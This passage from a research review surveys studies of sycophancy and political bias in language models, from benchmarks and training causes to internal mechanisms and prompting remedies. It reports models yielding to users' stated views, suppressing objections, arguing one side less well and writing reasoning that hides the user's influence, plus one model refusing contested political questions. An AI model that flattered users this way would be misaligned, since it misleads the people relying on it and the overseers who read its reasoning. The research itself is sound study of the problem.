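Across 13 models, the median share of claims in the sycophant class was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. Llama 4 Maverick went from 34% to 95%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 37% and kept a consistent position on 55% of claims in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 5% of claims when users asked and 8% when they argued. Kimi K2 became slightly less sycophantic when users argued.

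No class captures the one-sided yielding seen in GPT-5.4 mini. A model that agrees with the supporter and stays neutral with the other two users is classed as inconsistent. If it also agrees with the undecided user, it is classed as leaning towards the claim, even though it changed its answer for the opponent. Only models that fully agree with both the supporter and the opponent are classed as sycophants. Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on 45% of claims when users asked for its opinion, and some of those cases may be one-sided yielding.

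The benchmark also tests whether models that have taken a position are harder to persuade than neutral ones. The researchers first took 55 combinations of model and claim where the model had stayed neutral with the undecided user. When a simulated user argued for one side, the model ended up on that side in 77% to 84% of conversations, depending on which language model played the user. In 200 other combinations, where the model had chosen a side and the user argued for the opposite one, the model changed sides in 59% to 71% of conversations.

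The simulated user's skill mattered more when the model already held a position. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three simulated users, beat the weakest by 6 points against neutral models and by 12 points against committed ones. Holding a position protected a few models well but others hardly at all. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 changed sides in only 6% to 27% of conversations, whichever model played the user, while Llama 4 Maverick changed sides every time when Opus played the user. The neutral and committed groups contained different mixes of models and claims, so the overall gap between them is hard to interpret.

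Single verdicts are unreliable, because two runs of the same conversation produced the same verdict only 79% of the time. The label "sycophant" may be too harsh, because the simulated users cited facts, data and international comparisons that could reasonably change a listener's mind. A control in which an undecided user relayed the same arguments from an article would show how much of the model's yielding is deference to the user.

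### Arguments from outside sources

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, come close to that control by removing the user's stance. They asked nine models neutral questions about 107 debates, supplied arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, and varied how many arguments favoured each side. The models had to pick one of two positions. Five models answered all the questions, and the other four answered only the ten on which those five disagreed most.

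Before the models read any arguments, at least 95% of their answers took the same side in 39% of the combinations of model and issue. In some other combinations, the models had little or no leaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, split evenly on whether historic statues should be removed. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

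A single dissenting argument could greatly change a model's answers. Given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was included among the critical ones, it opposed the law only 7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue where a single argument moved their answers by more than 50 points. However, each of the five models tested on the full set also had issues where even a one-sided selection of arguments did not change its answers. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position on contested political issues such as gun control (83% of the time), but the refusals largely stopped once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

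A model's firm answer to a neutral question poorly predicts how it will respond to new material. Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on whether it is good for a model to be open to new material, because a model that responds to arguments will also be influenced by whoever controls its sources.

### When a model argues one side better

A model's leaning can also affect how well it argues a case. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Most then talked to GPT-4o by voice for up to 12 minutes. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

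Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards its position, while those who talked to the "too far" version moved only 0.38 points towards its position. The version without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that the model itself leans that way.

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded how the chatbot argued.

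| What the judge looked for | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% |
| Hedged | 56–66% | 89% |
| Changed the subject to avoid an argument | 21–27% | 55% |
| Engaged with the user's reasons | 85% | 52% |
| Engaged with the reasons of users who disagreed | 83% | 25% |

The ranges in the table cover both the "not far enough" version and the version without a position, which did not differ significantly on those two measures. The last row is the most relevant to users with opposing stances. When the model defended "too far", it engaged with 92% of users who agreed with it but only a quarter of those who did not. Participants still rated the two versions about equally persuasive, so they had little chance of noticing that one argued less well.

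Frantzi and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between the assigned position and the model's own leaning, but they accept that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". They also told the model to maintain its position only if it was tenable, so if it retreated when a user raised a strong objection, it may have been following that instruction. The experiment covered one topic and one model, now retired. It varied the chatbot's position but did not assign opinions to users.

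### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models treat political views fairly, but they compare different things. OpenAI's October 2025 test uses five prompts with different political slants for each of 100 topics, according to *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT*. A grader scores each reply separately. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. It also found 30% less bias in two GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

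OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. That percentage is of all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is little help in estimating how often political answers are biased.

Anthropic uses a dual-stance test that pairs a prompt taking a left-leaning position with one taking a right-leaning position. It has reported political bias results for its models since February 2025. The version of the test it published in November 2025 contains 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Fortune (2025) reported, during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", that the aim is to give competing views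 "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A count of atomic opinions would detect this failure, because a polite reply without the requested arguments contains few opinions to match.

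Comparing the two replies in a pair can show that a model argues one side better, but not that it flatters both users equally, since both would get equally good one-sided texts. Anthropic therefore separately scores whether replies include opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes. OpenAI grades single replies, which should catch flattery of both sides but may miss small differences in how the model treats them.

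Anthropic's test covers only US politics and single exchanges, as Plushcap notes. Single exchanges can miss yielding that happens later in a conversation. In LLM-bias-bench, when users asked for an opinion, the share of replies that took their side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth. Anthropic's published scores are also for 2025 models that their developers have since replaced.

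### Two readings of resistance

A model that resists some users more than others may be biased against those users. On 17 of 20 US issues, the IssueBench models' default texts were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. A Republican who asks such a model for help will more often get hedges and counterarguments, and a weaker text than a Democrat would get, even if the model answers every request politely.

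The other reading is that the model is right to resist because the two sides do not have equally good evidence. For example, it should not agree with both a user who says the Earth is round and one who says it is flat. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about values. They note that a consistent stance may be desirable on 25 of their 212 issues, which concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Presenting two positions as equally strong is not neutral either, because it implies that the evidence for them is equally good, which may be false.

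Replies to users without a stance help to distinguish the two readings. If the evidence favoured a more open immigration policy, a model that followed the evidence would lean that way for everyone, but GPT-5.4 mini's lean was 0.02 for users without a stance, 0.04 for those who favoured restriction and 0.78 for those who favoured openness. Strong evidence might justify not moving towards users who favoured restriction, but it cannot explain why the model moved so far towards those who favoured openness. On climate change, the lean of 0.39 for users without a stance could reflect the evidence, but the lean was twice as large for users who already agreed.

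Many policy questions also combine facts with values, and a model can be justified in resisting a user's view on the facts but not on the values. If traffic data show that a congestion charge would shorten bus journeys, the model should keep saying so to a resident who opposes the charge. But the data do not settle whether shorter journeys are worth the cost to low-paid workers. On that question, the model should present the resident's objection as strongly to him as it would to someone who had stated no view.

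## Causes in training and inside the model

The most common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. Developers usually start by training a *reward model* on raters' comparisons of replies, so that it gives higher scores to the replies raters would be likely to choose. They then train the chat model to write replies that score highly.

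In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found evidence that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

### How training strengthens a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the explanation into mathematical form. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*:

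*P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])*

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training then looks for high-scoring replies without letting the model move too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

*new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ a constant*

where *β* is how hard the developer pushes for a high score. Suppose that before this training, 20% of a model's replies to supporters of the congestion charge leave out every objection, and that the reward model gives these replies half a point more than the rest. With *β* = 1, the share rises to 29%, and with *β* = 4 it rises to 65%. If the share had started at 1%, the stronger push would raise it only to 7%. A small bias in the scores can therefore have a large effect, but mostly on habits the model already has.

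Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia apply the formula to agreement with false beliefs, but it holds for any property of a reply, including how many opposing opinions the reply omits. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up.

### What raters prefer

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in three public collections of human comparisons. A model judge scored each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly validates it). Omitting a relevant concern scores 4 and implicit agreement scores 5, so the scale covers replies that favour the user without saying so. The main results combine all seven categories, so they do not show how human raters responded to omissions.

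| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, partly because ties were common. When the two replies differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

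Some of this preference for agreeable replies was reasonable, because many of the users' claims were true. But it also appeared for contested moral and interpersonal claims, the category closest to a debate about a congestion charge. For these claims, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 20 in Chatbot Arena and 3 in Community Alignment. For moral claims that the judge labelled invalid, the advantage was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and −2 in Community Alignment. The preference depends on who rates the replies and what the instructions ask for.

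The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a model judge in place of human raters, but did not train a model on these comparisons. Claude Opus wrote the judge's scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, which the researchers chose because they tended to make judges favour sycophancy. The prompt for the rules did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. At step 10, the gap was 0.3 percentage points. Some randomly selected values increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the experiment shows a possible cause but not how common it is.

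Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase appeared in every model and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic, but the result fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a political profile alone makes replies more one-sided.

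### Reward models and the GPT-4o update

Reward models prefer agreement much more strongly than the raters did. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had scored the correct answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the signal for user agreement from the models' internal activations, but could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

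Different tasks may explain the contrast with the raters, since Fein and colleagues scored answers to questions with known solutions and Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored whole conversations. Another possible reason is that developers build reward models from language models, which may already defer to users. Three of the five reward models shared a training procedure but started from different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. Human comparisons are therefore probably not the only source of the bias.

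The best-known case from a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, the model's memory of the user also made the problem worse.

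This supports the preference explanation, because the model's behaviour changed obviously after OpenAI changed what training rewarded. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of each change, so the effect of the rewards cannot be isolated. The account also implies that rewards can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem because none tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it.

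### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. Such models are first pretrained on large amounts of text, then learn to imitate example replies in *supervised fine-tuning*, and then go through preference training.

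Yang and colleagues used three existing tests, all scored as percentages. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, the second how often it sides with the user on a matter of opinion, and the third how often it shows social sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
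| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Disputed answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
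| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues also note that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. For opinions, that percentage understates the effect of preference training, because a model that ignored the user would score about 50, not 0. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. OLMo 3's opinion score rose most at a later stage, when its developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers.

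One limitation of the study is that larger models wrote many of the example replies used for fine-tuning, and those models had already gone through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have influenced the small models before their own preference training began.

### Where the two studies differ

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should counter sycophancy throughout training, beginning with the data for pretraining and fine-tuning, because measures aimed only at preference training may not be enough. They also suggest that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than raters' preferences do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing how developers collect and balance preference comparisons. These recommendations differ in emphasis but are compatible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what raters chose, but did not test what a model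 would learn from those choices. Yang and colleagues measured how models behaved after completed training stages, using different models and definitions of sycophancy.

Where their measurements overlap, they mostly agree. In all three model families, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred replies in the training data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. How much that difference matters is still an open question. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one fine-tuned model, one on the original comparisons and one on a balanced set in which the more agreeable reply is preferred half the time.

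Differences in method also explain some of the wider dispute about whether sycophancy begins in pretraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models and found two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model showed deference to claims in the prompt. Giving up an answer because the user objected, even though the user offered no reason or alternative, was largely absent in the pretrained models but present in every later version. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the first behaviour appears very early in pretraining.

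This seems to contradict the high scores for disputed answers in the table, where pretrained models yielded to the user most often. However, users in that test moved from simple disagreement to detailed reasons and citations, and the models answered in free text, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection without reasons and multiple-choice questions.

Counting changed answers can mislead about how much a user's claim influences a model. The model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log odds by more than the original answer's lead, so a shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1.5 but not a lead of 3. Later training makes models more confident in their answers, so a released model may change its answer less often than its pretrained version even when the user's claim influences both equally.

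### Layers, heads and directions

Other researchers look for the cause in the model's internal calculations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a long list of numbers called activations. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds to its values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the output of the last one determines the next token.

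Each layer contains several *attention heads*, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For instance, when the model is about to answer, one head might bring forward the information that the user favours option B.

A *steering direction* is a pattern of change in the activations that accompanies a behaviour. To find one for agreement, researchers take the average activations when the model agrees with the user and subtract the average activations when it does not. Adding the difference to the activations while the model is writing should make agreement more likely.

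Yang and colleagues found such a direction in each of their models. On 20 open-ended prompts, adding it raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but hardly changed OLMo 3's. They then measured how strongly each training text activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it similarly on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. These measurements are only indirect evidence about causes, and the direction may partly represent a cheerful tone, since the datasets with the highest scores contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad".

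### How a stated opinion changes an answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong option with "I believe the right answer is…". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate includes questions on which a model would have picked that wrong option anyway. Three of the models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) had only been pretrained, so preference training cannot explain their deference.

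The researchers also estimated which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. When the user stated no opinion, the correct answer then pulled ahead. When the user did state one, the user's answer took the lead at about layer 19, and the correct answer never gained a clear advantage.

To test for a causal effect, researchers swapped activations between versions of a question with and without the user's opinion. Inserting activations from the version without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the opposite swap produced sycophancy where there had been none. However, they made the swap at layer 32, where the model has almost finished computing its answer. The result confirms that the late activations contain the opinion's influence but does not show where that influence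 entered.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophantic agreement to a point before the model retrieves an answer. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. They then replaced the model's activations, one layer at a time, with those from the version without the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. A control that relabelled the options and contained no opinion showed that the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17.

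In Llama, a few attention heads in the earlier layers carried most of the influence of the user's opinion. The test used only questions where the model had adopted the user's opinion, and replacing the output of four of these heads cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the influence was spread across more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user replied to the model's first answer, when the questions had no options, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

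When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten heads were the same, and other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection.

In the same study, seven of the ten opinion heads were already among the strongest in the pretrained version of Llama, but the top heads had more than twice as much effect after later training. The heads that retrieve answers barely changed. Later training therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that pretraining created, although the comparison does not separate fine-tuning from preference training. The comparison also used a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because pretrained models have no firm concept of a user.

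### Facts and opinions inside the model

Results about factual answers may not apply to opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two model behaviours, accepting a false claim after correcting it and endorsing a user's opinion after first staying neutral. They calculated a steering direction for each and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

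The similarity was 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier trained to recognise factual sycophancy in Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. Chen and colleagues base their main results on Llama 3.1 8B, so the heads they found might not carry a user's view on a policy.

### Deference as updating on context

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models give in to users because they revise their answers in response to any information in the prompt, and give too much weight to users' unsupported claims. In one experiment, a user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answers, they followed whichever seemed more trustworthy, usually the source.

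They then looked for shared parts inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and wordings, while performance on unrelated tasks changed little. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. As a control, they removed random weights of similar size.

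When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same as in the original search. Two searches for sycophancy that used different examples shared 70% to 85% of their selected weights. Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources therefore only partly overlap inside the model.

This account explains why sycophancy exists before preference training and why it is hard to remove without side effects. Preference training could still contribute by teaching a model to give users' views more weight than they deserve. The models deferred about as much when told that the user would not see the answer, but a habit learned from approval could persist even then. The account also has limited scope, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights control excessive praise or social sycophancy.

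### From one answer to a long reply

Nearly all the evidence about internal mechanisms concerns the choice of a single answer. A reply about the congestion charge involves many choices, because after each point the model can raise an objection, add another reason in favour or stop. When Chen and colleagues moved the output of the opinion heads into an unrelated question, the effect was only about a fifth as large as when they moved the output of an answer-retrieving head. They conclude that the opinion heads point to the option the user prefers and do not contain its content. An open question about policy has no list of options, so the heads may work differently there.

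The training question is easier to extend. Researchers could run a dual-stance test on each released version of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and count the atomic opinions in the replies. The training stage after which suppression first appeared would indicate its likely source, either the example replies used in fine-tuning or the comparisons used in preference training.

To test whether the opinion heads help suppress objections, a researcher could give a model the same half-finished reply twice, once after a supporter's request and once after a request with no stated view. At each new token, the researcher would replace the opinion heads' output in the supporter's version with their output in the neutral version. If the missing objections returned, and replacing other heads in the same layers did not bring them back, the opinion heads would be partly responsible for the suppression. The reverse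 replacement should then remove objections from the neutral reply, and the test should also work with an opponent's request. If the objections returned but the extra arguments for the charge remained, suppression and amplification would have at least partly separate causes.

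## Reducing the bias

Telling a model not to flatter is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable and sometimes makes the bias worse. Bhalla and Gligorić compared it with a more elaborate prompt on 500 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. After each question, the user added a short remark without giving reasons, such as "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case".

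Their measure, SWAY, compares the model's answers under opposite remarks:

*S = log₁₀ ( [P(yes | user suggests yes) + τ] ÷ [P(yes | user suggests no) + τ] )*

Each *P* is the share of questions that the model answers with yes, and *τ* is a constant of one millionth that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of questions when the user suggests yes and to 40% when the user suggests no, *S* is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means that the user's suggestion had no effect, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the suggestion. Every answer is a single word, so the measure needs neither a correct answer nor a model judge.

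Without any remedy, the six models tested had these average scores on three tasks of 500 items each.

| Task | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Was the writer of a Reddit post in the wrong? | 0.13 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.52 (Mistral Large 3) |
| Which of two answers is better? | 0.25 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.35 (Mistral Large 3) |
| Contested yes-or-no questions | −0.06 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.66 (Gemma 3 4B) |

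Models generally followed the user more when the remark sounded more certain, and most when it was an instruction such as "Consider that it is certainly the case". Questions had less effect and could push the model toward the opposite answer. When the user asked "Isn't it certainly the case?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes about a ninth as often as when the user asked whether it was certainly not the case.

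Using a ratio makes some scores hard to compare. Suppose a model says yes to 99% of questions when the user suggests yes and to 90% when the user suggests no. *S* is 0.04. If we count the "no" answers instead, the shares are 10% and 1%, and *S* is 1.0 for the same replies. BASIL uses log odds, which do not have this problem. Mistral's average of 1.35 includes a score of 5.97 for one wording, where Mistral never chose the first answer when the user suggested it was not the better one. The arbitrary constant *τ* determines the size of that score. Without that wording, the average is 0.93.

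### Asking for the opposite case

The plain instruction told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence their answer. On the contested questions, it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user. It only partly reduced the bias in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In general, it worked least well when the user sounded certain, which is when the bias was largest.

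The more elaborate prompt gave the model ten worked examples and asked it to answer five questions in writing:

1. What does the user suggest, and what do I think?
2. What would I answer if the user had suggested the opposite?
3. Which side is more plausible from general knowledge?
4. What would I answer if I ignored the user's assumption?
5. What is my final answer?

The table shows average scores on the contested questions when the user sounded certain.

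| Model | No remedy | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Models did not get these scores by always giving the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, still said yes to 58.5% of questions when the user sounded unsure. The same ten examples also reduced sycophancy for most models on the two other tasks, although it rose for Gemma in one condition.

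Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted users, and the prompt did not correct this. When users were less certain, the prompt made Haiku resist more. The worked examples may be part of the cause, because the model's first answer contradicts the user in all ten. An obvious improvement would be to have the first answer agree with the user in half of them.

The experiment also lacks a control for written reasoning. The plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, while the five questions made the model write out its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning of any kind rather than from considering the opposite case. The longer prompt and reply also use more tokens per request.

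### Hiding the user's position

A model cannot favour the user's side if its input does not show which side that is. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about washing up. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which came first, so this was a dual-stance test with identical facts.

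The researchers measured how much the label changed the log odds of siding with a given account. The average change was 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. A change of 9.3 is enough to take a model from a 1% chance of choosing one side to a 99% chance. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user on average, but went against the user in a minority of disputes.

Instructions did little to reduce Qwen's bias, and its change stayed above 11. They reduced GPT-4.1's bias more, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a change of −5.9, a clear bias against the user.

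The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that had read the same accounts labelled with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". This reduced the bias far more than any instruction, but some remained because the models accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it did and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%.

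Christian and Mazor interpret this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because a model that gives some weight to the copy's verdict and some to the label "my side" would produce the same pattern without any intention to please.

Passing the copy's answer straight to the user would remove the remaining effect of the label, but it would also leave out anything useful that the copy had not seen, such as the opponent's early bakery deliveries in the congestion charge example. The copy also keeps the model's own leaning, so hiding the user's view does not make an answer balanced.

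To reduce the bias, the information has to be absent from the conversation. In a related experiment on decisions about people, such as loans and promotions, the researchers compared answers with those a model gave without seeing the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.9 in log odds. When the user followed the original with a redacted version in the same conversation and asked the model to consider only that version, the average difference rose to 7.3, even though the average preference for particular groups was no longer significant.

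Models are also unreliable at selecting what to hide. When Christian and Mazor let models consult a copy of themselves about a dispute, the models rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. In the experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its requests to the copy, depending on the instruction. A political stance may be harder to remove than a pronoun, because it can be implicit in the choice of words. Calling the copy also makes each reply slower and more expensive.

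### Reasoning before answering

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps even without instructions to consider the other side. They gave six models about 3,000 questions with a right answer and about 3,000 without one, covering everyday dilemmas, feedback on arguments and social attitudes. The user suggested an answer the model had not originally chosen, and the model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first.

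The table shows how often the models adopted the user's suggestion. For questions with a right answer, it includes only those the model had originally answered correctly.

| Model | Right answer exists: direct | Right answer exists: with reasoning | No right answer: direct | No right answer: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 41% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 27% | 13% |
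| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The last two columns follow from counts by Feng and colleagues, who sorted questions by how the model responded with and without reasoning. These counts cover 63% to 94% of the questions without a right answer, depending on the model.

The researchers conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy. For questions with a right answer, the results support this in every model except Claude. For questions without one, reasoning helped mainly when the prompt attributed the suggestion to a Stanford professor, in which case it cut GPT-3.5's sycophancy rate from 89% to 55%. When the suggestion was the user's own, reasoning increased agreement in three of the six models. Contested policy questions are closer to this last case, so reasoning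 alone looks like a weak remedy for bias on them. However, all six models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Reasoning can also make the remaining bias harder to notice. When models followed the user on questions with a right answer, their reasoning often supported one answer and then switched abruptly to the user's. Some of it contained invented facts or wrong calculations. On questions without a right answer, the most common fault was one-sidedness, where the model listed the advantages of the user's option and ignored its drawbacks. This is suppression in the reasoning. The researchers classified only reasoning that ended in agreement with the user, so it is unclear how common one-sided arguments are when the user has no influence.

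Sentence structure, vocabulary, tone and length were much the same whether or not the user had made a suggestion. Even when a model reasoned its way back to its original answer, its reasoning usually contained no mention of the user's suggestion. A reviewer who reads the reasoning for signs of flattery could therefore miss the problem, whereas counting the opinions on each side would reveal missing objections. Reasoning can also improve an average while making particular cases worse, as it did for neutral positions in Liu and colleagues' experiment on passing arguments between models.

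### Counting opinions before summarising

A model can write a fairer summary if it first establishes what the source contains. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to work out how many texts were on each side before writing a summary that reflected those numbers. They tested five models on sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets, with either half or three-quarters of each set on one side. The experiment varied the mix of sources but not the reader's stance.

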